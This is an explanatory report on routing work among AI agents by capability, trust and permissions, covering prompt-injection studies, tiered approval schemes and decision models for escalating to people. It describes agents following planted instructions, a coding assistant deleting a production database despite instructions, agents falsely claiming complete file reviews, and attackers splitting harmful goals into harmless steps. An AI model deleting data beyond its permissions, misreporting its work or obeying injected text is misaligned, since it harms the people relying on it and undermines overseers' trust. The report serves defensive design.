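# Routing tasks among AI agents with different trust levels and permissions

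## What it means to assign work by capability, trust and permission

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to pursue a goal that someone gave it. Most current agents run on a large language model, and their tools let them search files, send email, run code or move money. When several agents share a job, one of them, the orchestrator, usually splits it and assigns the parts to the others, its sub-agents. Routing is the choice of which agent, model or person gets a task. Delegation also gives the recipient some authority to act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability as well. Routing a task to the wrong recipient wastes effort, and if that recipient has authority to act, it can also spend money or delete records.

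Whoever assigns a task needs to know each candidate agent's capability, trust level and permissions, which people often fail to distinguish when they call an agent "good". Capability is how likely the agent is to do a task correctly when it tries. Trust level is how far others may rely on the agent's conduct, judged from evidence about its errors, its exposure to manipulation and its intentions. A permission is something the surrounding software lets the agent do, regardless of what the agent is told or tries to do.

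### How the three come apart

Suppose a company uses the strongest available model to compare suppliers' websites. One page contains, in text too small for a person to notice, an instruction to email the company's price list to an outside address. An agent that follows this hidden instruction as if its user had given it has fallen for a prompt injection, and an agent that is very good at comparing suppliers can still make this mistake. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents with instructions planted in emails, code files and web pages. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Each of the 13 models fell for some attacks, at rates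 from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability correlated only weakly with resistance.

Newer models have replaced the ones in that competition, and its rules favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and make no claim about how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Even a low rate matters when attackers can easily make many attempts, since at 0.5% an attacker who sends two hundred emails succeeds once on average.

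The opposite case is an agent that can do little but does it dependably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. Its measure of consistent outcomes shows why reliability is separate from capability. The measure is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs when a task is repeated several times. An agent that always solves the same three tasks in ten and always fails the other seven scores 1, the maximum, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0, although it succeeds more often overall. A manager can use the first agent safely by giving it only the three tasks it solves. Across 15 models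 and two benchmarks, the study found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. It excluded deliberate attacks, so a high score on its measures is only part of the case for trusting an agent.

Permission is independent of capability and trust. Rabanser and colleagues recall an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Those instructions were text, which a model may or may not follow. If the assistant had held read-only credentials, the deletion would have failed whatever the model produced. An agent may also have a permission that nothing in its record justifies, because someone set up the account that way. Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs.

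### A refund request

In a simple example, a customer emails a company to ask for a refund. A reading agent sees the email but can only pass a summary with the order number, amount and reason to an orchestrator, which assigns the work. A payment agent may refund up to $100, and a person approves anything larger.

The designer of this system has to make four decisions. The first is who does each task, which is called routing. The second is what authority they have to do it. Here the payment software enforces the $100 limit, which would be far weaker if it were only a sentence in the payment agent's instructions. The third is which person or AI system reviews the work, before or after the money moves. The fourth is when to ask a person. Passing a decision to a reviewer with more authority, usually a person, is called escalation, and in this system the amount alone triggers it.

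The reading agent gets a low trust level because strangers write its input, and it would get the same level even if it ran on the best model in the company. Denying it access to the payment tool reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose an email asks for $95 and contains a hidden line telling the reading agent to describe the claim as already verified. The reading agent writes "verified" in its summary, the orchestrator forwards the request, and the payment agent pays. No agent has exceeded its permissions, and no person is told about the payment because $95 is below the limit, which caps the loss but does not prevent it. Security researchers call a program in the payment agent's position a confused deputy.

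Tomašev and colleagues describe this weakness with a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. In a chain of agents, a wide zone lets a small distortion pass from one end to the other. They also list properties of a task that should govern how closely to watch it, including how easy the result is to verify and to undo. By these tests, the company should check the refund claim before paying, because it can quickly compare the claim with its order records and may be unable to recover the money from a dishonest customer. A draft reply to the same customer needs much less checking, since nothing happens until someone sends it. Published schemes that grade permissions in levels rest on similar distinctions.

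### The Contract Net Protocol

The problem of dividing work among programs is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) addressed it for networks of separate processors, or nodes, with no shared memory or central controller. Smith called matching jobs to idle nodes the "connection problem" and proposed solving it with something like commercial contracting. The node with a job to give out is the manager, and the node that does it is the contractor. These roles apply only to that job, so a node can manage one job while working as the contractor on another.

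His main example was a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Node 25, the manager, can process signals but has no sensors. It broadcasts an announcement describing the task, the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in area A), the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received, here by distance to the manager, and an idle node bids on the one it ranks highest. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors. The manager ranks the bids and awards node 42 a contract to use two of the three. Both nodes must agree to the contract, though the manager chooses bids for a good spread of locations and sensor types while the contractor prefers a manager close by.

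The contractor then does the work, sending interim results if the manager asked for them and a final report at the end. It may also split its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager of its own subcontractors, so a hierarchy forms as the work proceeds. Bids are binding. A manager can terminate a contract along with all its outstanding subcontracts, and can announce the task again if a contractor breaks down. A manager that already knows the right node can offer it the task directly, without bidding.

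Even honest bidding does not always produce the best assignment. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 memo by Davis and Smith, gives an example with two managers and two bidders. Manager A rates bidder X at 0.9 and bidder Y at 0.8; manager B rates X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2. Both prefer X. If A gets X and B gets Y, the ratings add up to 1.1. Giving X to B and Y to A would make 1.6, but neither manager can see this without knowing the other's ratings. Davis and Smith accepted the loss as a consequence of having no central controller, and reported that it did little harm in their few experiments.

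The memo describes cooperation as "benevolent problem solving behavior" among systems "perfectly willing to accommodate one another", and it treats access control and protection as concerns of a different field, the networking of machines that serve separate purposes. The protocol reflects this at each step. A node checks for itself whether it meets the conditions for bidding. The manager chooses among bidders based on what they report about themselves. A bidder can name procedures or data it lacks, and the manager can send them along with the award. There is a recovery procedure for a contractor that stops working, but none for one that returns a false report. These assumptions were reasonable for a network of sensors that one organisation built for one purpose.

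### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied what happens when a principal, such as an employer, delegates to an agent, such as an employee, whose interests differ and who knows things the principal does not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this theory to orchestrators and sub-agents. Hidden information is what the agent knows about itself before it gets the job, much as a seller may know that a used car is defective. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards, out of the principal's sight. Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal intended and the actual result. In the paper's example, a mine owner cannot see whether a worker makes an effort, and effort raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the owner's expected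 profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find makes effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

How much of this applies to software is debatable. The problem of hidden information does apply, because a sub-agent has read material that its orchestrator has not, its reasoning may never reach the orchestrator, and nobody can determine its dispositions from its numerical parameters. Whether interests conflict is less certain. Rauba and colleagues point to experiments in which models pursued their own goals and deceived their overseers. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite similar laboratory results as a warning. In the refund system, a planted instruction can give an agent a conflicting goal even if it has none of its own. Bonuses are also a doubtful remedy, since an agent may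 not value them. The economic theory also recommends screening agents beforehand and monitoring them afterwards, which do not depend on what the agent values.

### What language-model agents changed

Systems built on language models have returned to Smith's arrangement of managers and contractors, but without much of what made it safe. Bids are the clearest example. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and asked a second copy of each model to estimate the chance of success. After seeing the finished work, the copies gave average estimates of 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual success rates were 22%, 35% and 27%. A manager that trusted the highest estimate would have picked the model with the lowest success rate. Estimates made before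 work began are closer to bids, but Gemini 3 Pro's were no safer to rely on, averaging 99%.

Even if a router can't take such estimates at face value, it might still use them to rank tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would pass from the ones they would fail. This ability was slight in Kaddour and colleagues' data. Given one success and one failure, the estimate made beforehand was higher for the success between 53% and 64% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 100 tasks, the margins of error reach down to about chance. A statistical correction fitted to past results can bring the average estimate into line with the true success rate, but it doesn't improve the ranking. An orchestrator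 therefore has more to gain from a record of each agent's past results than from asking the agent to predict its own success.

An agent's final report can also be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents reported after reviewing sets of files with logs of what they had opened. The agents ran on twelve recent models. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though reading a single line counted as touching a file. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The percentages will not hold for agents' work in general, because the study used only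 five scenarios, all designed to be demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the results are enough to show that an agent's report should not be treated as proof that it did the work.

Outside text can also change what an agent is trying to do. A contract net message had a type and labelled slots, so a node could not mistake a sensor reading for an award. A language model receives its instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text. It relies on training to tell them apart, which sometimes fails, as the competition showed.

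Agents can also subcontract work without being told to. The prompts in the main experiment by Smyth and colleagues neither required nor forbade sub-agents, yet Claude Sonnet 5 started some in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74. In a further 1,200 runs on six models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Agents covered more files when they had to delegate, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete did not disclose the gap. Each new sub-agent also needs permissions. Before the payment agent starts a helper, the company has to decide whether the helper may also pay out $100 and whether the two share one limit.

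### What each kind of evidence can show

A framework or official guideline records what its publisher recommends, but doesn't show whether anyone follows it or whether following it helps. Mathematical and formal models give results that hold whenever their assumptions are met, so their usefulness depends on how closely real agents meet those assumptions. Benchmark experiments measure how often something happens under conditions the experimenters chose, and can compare systems fairly even when the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. In experiments on human or AI reviewers, researchers know which actions were harmful, so they can calculate the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful actions the reviewers missed. Measurements from deployed systems cover real work, but nobody has a full count of the harmful actions, so any false-negative rate is an estimate. An incident report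 shows that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody counted the times the same arrangement worked.

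## Frameworks and official guidance on graded permissions

Most published advice on what agents may do recommends graded permissions, under which an agent acts alone when little can go wrong and needs a person's consent when a lot can. AI researchers, cloud companies, security agencies and lawmakers have all produced versions of this. These proposals draw on long experience with human organisations and ordinary software, but they are mostly untested on AI agents. The most detailed, by Tomašev and colleagues, reports no experiments, and the Amazon and Microsoft documentation described below gives no figures for how much harm the recommended settings prevent.

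### Matching authority to the task

Tomašev and colleagues start by listing eleven attributes of a task that a delegator (the person or agent handing it over) should weigh: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources required, legal and other constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Some of these matter mostly for price and scheduling. Verifiability, reversibility, criticality (how bad a failure would be) and contextuality (how much background, often sensitive, the agent has to see) bear most on how much authority to grant. The first two determined how closely to check the refund claim. A task that needs no private background can go to an agent with a low trust level, because that agent will have little to leak.

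Verifiability also determines how to divide the work. The paper's "contract-first decomposition" requires a delegator to hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise to keep splitting it until each part can be checked. The company in the refund example can't precisely verify "handle this complaint", but it could split the task into finding the order, confirming the delivery date, calculating the refund its policy allows, and paying, then check each part against its own records. It could not use those records to check whether the vase really arrived broken. For work that nobody can easily verify, the framework relies on a highly trusted agent or resource-intensive oversight, so splitting reduces the part of the job that depends on trust but doesn't eliminate it.

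A check also catches only the faults it looks for. The paper's list of threats includes an agent that completes its task but hides a backdoor in the result, which an ordinary test of whether the result works would not catch. Because negotiating and checking add overhead, the framework exempts short, predictable, low-stakes tasks from the whole procedure.

Monitoring can check only the final result or follow the work throughout, which takes more resources but suits long or critical tasks. Both are harder when agents delegate in a chain. If agent A delegates to B, and B passes part of the job to C, A may have no agreement with C and no way to see its work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a cryptographically signed report, so that A has to judge only how well B monitors. An independent party would certify B's methods. The signature proves who wrote the report,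 but not that the report is true. Smyth and colleagues found agents that claimed to have read files they had never opened, and those agents could have signed their false claims too.

### Permissions that follow an agent's record

The framework separates reputation, which is an agent's public record, from trust, which is the standard a delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with a good record can still fall short of the standard for a dangerous job. Agents with low trust work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with little intervention. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks, and they suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for specific skills. These credentials help, but a thousand correct $20 refunds would still be weak evidence of how an agent handles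 a $5,000 claim, and any record becomes less useful when the operator replaces the agent's underlying model.

For routine work that is easy to undo, the framework allows standing permissions, which an agent holds all the time because of its certification, its record or the organisation it belongs to. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, an agent would instead receive access only for as long as a task requires it, with a person's approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, an automatic "circuit breaker" cancels its active permissions along the whole chain of delegation. This limits a continuing failure, but it can't prevent a single irreversible mistake by an agent with a clean record, because it acts only after some sign of trouble.

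An agent that delegates further should pass on only the authority the new task needs, a rule computer scientists have formalized for delegation tokens. Tomašev and colleagues add meta-permissions, which govern what an agent may grant to others. An agent can be competent at its own job and still be a poor judge of whether another agent is competent or honest. The payment agent might be allowed to refund $100, while a meta-permission bars it from giving any of that power to a helper or requires an outside verifier to approve the transfer. If the verifier approved the transfer and the two agents did not share one limit, each could refund $100, for a total of $200.

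### Four tiers of permission

Eleven attributes are too many to weigh every time an agent wants to do something. Practical schemes usually reduce them to how far someone can undo the action and how much harm it could do, and sort actions on those two axes into a few tiers: act freely, act and notify someone, ask first, and never. The refund company might sort five actions like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Tier |
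|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Nothing to undo | Small | Act freely |
| Mark the order "refund requested" | Yes | Small | Act freely |
| Pay a $60 refund that matches the order | Often not | Up to $60 | Act and notify |
| Pay a $400 refund | Often not | Up to $400 | Ask first |
| Raise the payment agent's own $100 limit | Yes | Affects every later payment | Never |

Two of these actions rank high on one axis and low on another. The company may never recover a mistaken $60 refund, but if every irreversible action needed approval, a person would have to review every refund and the agents would save little work. An administrator can reverse a raised limit in seconds, but while it lasts it removes the check on all other payments, so an estimate of harm has to include what an action makes possible later. The "never" tier is also the simplest to enforce, since the company withholds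 the permission and no request reaches a busy reviewer.

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (listed by TechInformed) published joint guidance on adopting agents. According to CyberScoop, the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and they leave it to the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

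### How Amazon and Microsoft put it

*Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page in the guide that Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, publishes for people who build agents, divides actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions are autonomous, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Read literally, "irreversible" includes the $60 refund, so a person would have to approve it. A security page in the same guide, *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. Its baseline lets only read-only operations run freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. An agent could mark the order without asking under the first page but would need a reviewer under the second. Because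 the labels alone don't settle ordinary cases like these, a company that adopts the tiers still has to write its own list of actions.

The security page gives more guidance on applying the tiers. AWS advises builders to classify each action with fixed rules. A language model should only suggest a classification, which the rules then check. A model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent could be misled by the same planted instruction and label a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS also allows standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern of action once and later actions that match it go through. Each approval should cover a specific command or resource, be revocable, and either exclude riskier operations or require periodic reconfirmation for them. AWS warns that approving every future action of a given type removes human oversight of that type. If a reviewer does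 not answer in time, the request should go to someone else or fail safely, which usually means blocking the action.

AWS sorts actions by their likely effects, but Microsoft's documentation for an agent that diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services describes controls that depend mostly on the occasion for acting. The agent has two modes. In Review mode, the default for responding to incidents, it proposes a repair and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it makes the repair and reports afterwards. Customers set the mode for each trigger or scheduled task, within a limit that applies to the whole agent. The same restart can therefore need approval on a live system but not on a test system.

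Microsoft also separates approval from access. The mode determines whether the agent must ask before acting, and its permissions determine whether it can reach the resource. An agent in Autonomous mode that lacks a permission still cannot act alone and must request temporary access on a user's behalf. In Review mode, the user may see two prompts, one to consent to the action and another to lend the access. A payment agent with unlimited access and a mandatory approval step is only as safe as its reviewer. With a $100 cap, the agent cannot pay $400 even if a planted instruction has fooled everyone involved, unless someone lends it wider access.

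Microsoft recommends watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching triggers to Autonomous if the team consistently approves their proposals. This produces a record of the agent's performance on the actual job with little effort. However, reviewers may approve consistently because they have stopped reading the proposals rather than because the proposals are good, and experiments on people who check agents give some reason to worry about this.

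### NIST's work on agent identity

Graded permissions work only if the software enforcing them can identify the agent making each request. If a payment agent logs in with the finance manager's password, the payment system applies her limits instead of the agent's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on this problem for much of 2026.

Its first document, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists mostly of questions. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent when its necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Others are how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether its user has a right to see the combined result. The proposed project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave aside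 outside agents from untrusted sources.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* cited reports from respondents and others in the field that people were sharing their passwords with agents and that developers were giving agents long-lived access keys. Shared passwords make it hard to establish afterwards who did what, and the keys work for anyone who obtains a copy. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it, with narrow and short-lived credentials. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital credentials that software presents to gain entry.

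*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) turned this work into ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement as the stakes rise, and a record of actions that the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. On this view, stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of controlled delegation, least privilege, rules kept outside the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, so the principles are a design target for now. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

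Officials agree on least privilege more readily than on how often a person should take part. At an October event in Washington reported by MeriTalk, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection argued that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies with fewer staff could keep a person involved at every step, and preferred restricted privileges, continuous monitoring and reports after the fact. NIST's August post supports part of each position. It treats human approval as valuable but warns of "consent fatigue", and compares an agent that asks too often to an attacker who floods someone's phone with login prompts until the person taps "approve". Tomašev and colleagues similarly conclude that routine steps should pass smoothly, and that the system should require a justification or manual work from the overseer only when stakes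 or uncertainty are high.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The guidance so far is voluntary. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that refunds purchases would probably fall outside that class.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit its risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's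 output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Apart from that special case, Article 14 does not require approval before each action. It grades whole systems by their purpose, while the AWS guide's tiers grade individual actions. A company could therefore use tiers as one way to comply, but having them would not be enough. A stop button, for example, offers little protection if an agent can complete a hundred transactions before its overseer notices the first.

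None of this binds providers yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Evidence on whether Article 14 improves oversight is therefore some years away.

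### When harm comes from a sequence

The main objection to permission tiers is that they classify single actions, while harm can come from a series of actions that are each acceptable. Fifty refunds of $95 cost the company $4,750 without a person reviewing any of them. An agent might also use only read permissions to look up a customer's address, read her delivery times and summarise when her house is empty. Tomašev and colleagues note in their discussion of security that an attacker can break a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts, and that the intent may show only when someone puts the results together. Splitting tasks into small verifiable pieces, as their framework recommends, could make that intent easier to miss.

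When the danger comes from repetition, rules can be based on past actions as well as the current one. AWS's security page recommends adding to the fixed classification signals such as the frequency of requests, the time of day and recent anomalies. The refund company could send every payment to a person once the day's total passes $500. This rule takes little effort to implement, can be enforced, and would stop the fifty refunds at the sixth. It works because payments are easy to add up, but nobody has an equally simple running total for how much an agent has learned about a customer.

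NIST's August post also mentions an approved "flight plan", in which a person reviews the agent's intended sequence of actions before it starts and answers one request instead of twenty. But agents often change course when they meet something unexpected, the difficulty Booth and colleagues raised about least privilege. An agent with a strict plan will have to keep stopping for fresh approval, while a loose plan will permit sequences the reviewer never considered. Tomašev and colleagues propose a compromise for long chains, in which an agent must, at set points, either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or halt and ask the human for renewed authority. It is unclear what liability would mean for software with no money of its own, so much would depend in practice on the company behind the agent.

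Designers can also avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of permissions, as the refund company does when it denies the payment tool to the agent that reads customers' emails. That agent then can't issue a payment itself, but it can still pass along a false "verified" in a summary. One countermeasure, which Booth and colleagues list among their areas of interest, is to track where an agent's data came from and use that to decide what the agent may do. A payment whose only justification traces back to the customer's own email could then move from "act and notify" to "ask first", even at $95. This reply to the objection fits the refund case best because it addresses the reason the payment is unsafe. It is also the hardest for the software to support, because the origin of a claim has to be preserved while one model after another rewrites it.

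All of these replies assume that someone can see the whole sequence. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three kinds of system: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. Inside one company, an administrator can add up the payments and revoke permissions everywhere. If a dishonest customer's agent instead sends one $95 claim to each of fifty shops, each shop's daily total changes little, and detecting the pattern would require the shops to share information that their permission systems do not collect.

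## Mathematical models of who should do a task and when to ask a person

The refund company set its $100 limit by judgement, and the published tiers leave every company to set its own limits that way. A mathematical model can calculate such a limit if someone supplies each agent's cost, its error rate and the harm an error does. The simplest models treat those numbers as known and fixed, while more complex ones estimate them from past cases or adjust as results come in.

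### Expected cost

Suppose agent *i* costs *c* per task and gets the task wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong result does harm *L*. The expected cost of using that agent is *c* + *pL*, which is its price plus the harm weighted by how often it happens. The best choice is the candidate with the lowest total. Here are three candidates for assessing a refund claim, with all amounts in cents:

| Candidate | Price | Error rate | Expected cost | Cheapest when *L* is |
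|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 10% | 1 + 0.10*L* | below about 67 |
| Agent B | 5 | 4% | 5 + 0.04*L* | about 67 to 2,750 |
| Person | 60 | 2% | 60 + 0.02*L* | above 2,750 |

The more expensive of two candidates becomes the better choice when an error costs more than the difference in their prices divided by the difference in their error rates. B costs 4 cents more than A and errs 6 percentage points less often, so B is better when an error costs more than about 67 cents (4 / 0.06). The person costs 55 cents more than B and errs 2 percentage points less often, so the person is better than B when an error costs more than $27.50 (55 cents / 0.02).

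If a mistaken refund loses the whole payment, the company's $100 limit is therefore far too high. If the company can recover three quarters of a mistaken refund, *L* is a quarter of the refund, and the model's limit rises to $110. The tiers treat reversibility as a separate axis, while this model includes it in the size of *L*.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10,000 should not treat the two as equal, and a hard cap on payments protects it better than an average does.

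### When a checker is worth its price

The company could also add a checker that reviews A's work for 2 cents. If the checker catches 70% of A's errors and the company can fix those at no cost, 3% of tasks still go wrong and the expected cost is 3 + 0.03*L*. B alone has a higher price and a higher error rate, so A with the checker is cheaper at every *L*. The person is now the cheapest of these options only when *L* is above $57. If the company also bought the checker for B, and it caught 70% of B's errors too, the total would be 7 + 0.012*L*, and the person would never be the cheapest option.

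The 70% has to be the checker's success rate on A's own errors. A checker can do well on mistakes in general and badly on A's, for instance because both run on similar models and misread the same claims. If this overlap cuts the rate to 30%, the expected cost becomes 3 + 0.07*L*, which is more than A alone costs when *L* is below 67 and more than B alone costs when *L* is above it. At 67 all three options cost about 7.7 cents, so adding the checker never saves money. If the checker caught 50% of A's errors, adding it would save money only when *L* is between 40 and 200.

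Experiments on AI checkers have measured how strongly the errors of different models correlate. False alarms also add cost. If the checker wrongly blocked 10% of A's correct work and each block cost 10 cents to sort out, false alarms would add 0.9 cents per task, nearly half the checker's own price.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

These comparisons use average error rates, but an agent that can tell hard cases from easy ones might handle the easy ones and hand off the rest. In 1970 Chow published the optimal rule for doing so. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *c*. An answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the agent should answer when *p* is above 1 − *c* and abstain otherwise. If *c* is 0.2, the agent needs to be more than 80% sure. It only needs to know which side of that threshold *p* is on, as *Classification with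 Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same reasoning to language-model agents. Their threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a person's labour to the cost of an error. If a person costs 60 cents and an error costs 240 cents, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimates of its own accuracy raises the expected cost. An agent that overrates itself by 10 points will act when its real chance of being right is as low as 65%. If that chance is 70%, the agent will act at an average cost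 of 72 cents, although asking a person would cost 60 cents.

Researchers tested which thresholds models use in practice by giving eight models decisions from records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical prediction was for cases of that kind. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, and above 100% for two other models. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold, so a company that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how often it consults people.

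Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation improved their choices, mainly when they also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87% with both changes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples that compared the expected losses from acting and escalating. Apart from one borderline case, it chose correctly in every test, including those on a type of decision absent from its training. It still needed to be given the error rate, because when they removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%.

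An agent may also have to decide partway through a task whether to hand it over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand its work to a more reliable senior one. The junior should hand over when its current chance of being right falls below *q* − *γ*/*L* + *k*/*L*, where *q* is the senior's chance of being right, *γ* is the price of handing over, *L* is the harm from a wrong answer, and *k* is what the junior would still spend to finish. With agent B as the senior and a harm of 100 cents, the threshold is 0.96 − 0.05, or 91%, once the junior has nothing left to spend. It is slightly higher earlier on, because handing over then also saves the junior's remaining costs. The formula compares only handing over now with finishing alone, and omits the option of working a little longer before deciding.

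### Learning to defer

In Chow's rule every abstention has the same cost, as if the person who takes over were equally good at every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the cost depend on whether the expert gets that particular case right. Their system has two parts, a classifier *h* that gives answers and a rejector *r* that decides who answers. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, let *m* be the expert's answer, and let *r*(*x*) be 0 if the classifier answers and 1 if the expert does. In its simplest form, the loss for that case is

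1[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] · 1[*r*(*x*) = 0] + 1[*m* ≠ *y*] · 1[*r*(*x*) = 1],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The loss is therefore 1 whenever the final answer is wrong, whoever gave it, and the aim is to make its average over all cases as small as possible.

The best rule is to choose, for each case, the option with the lower chance of error. If the system answers, it should choose the most probable answer, and its chance of error is 1 minus that answer's probability. If it defers, the chance of error is 1 minus the expert's chance of being right on a case like this. So it should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer.

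A person can be less accurate than a classifier overall and still be worth asking about some cases. Suppose a fifth of refund claims involve damaged goods. On those claims, the classifier is right 60% of the time and the person 80%. On the others, the classifier is right 95% of the time and the person 85%. The classifier alone gets 88% of all claims right, and the person alone gets 84%. If the system sends only the damaged-goods claims to the person, it gets 92% right. If asking the person costs money, the expected savings from fewer errors must exceed that cost. At 60 cents per claim, the person's 20-point advantage on damaged goods justifies asking only if an error costs more than $3.

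This rule is harder to learn from past cases than to state. Training usually makes small changes to a model's numerical parameters and keeps those that reduce the loss. But the number of wrong answers usually stays the same after a small change and then jumps when a decision flips, so it provides little information about which changes would help. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer and have the model divide 100% among all the options. The surrogate loss falls when the model gives a larger share to the correct answer and, in cases where the expert was right, to "defer" as well.

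The surrogate is provably consistent, which means that the model that minimises it also follows the best rule. At the minimum, each answer's share is its probability divided by the sum of 1 and the expert's chance of being right, and the share for "defer" is the expert's chance divided by the same sum. In the refund example, a damaged-goods claim whose two possible answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% gives shares of 33%, 22% and, for "defer", 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system correctly defers to the expert. For an ordinary claim, the shares are 51%, 3% and 46%, so the system answers for itself.

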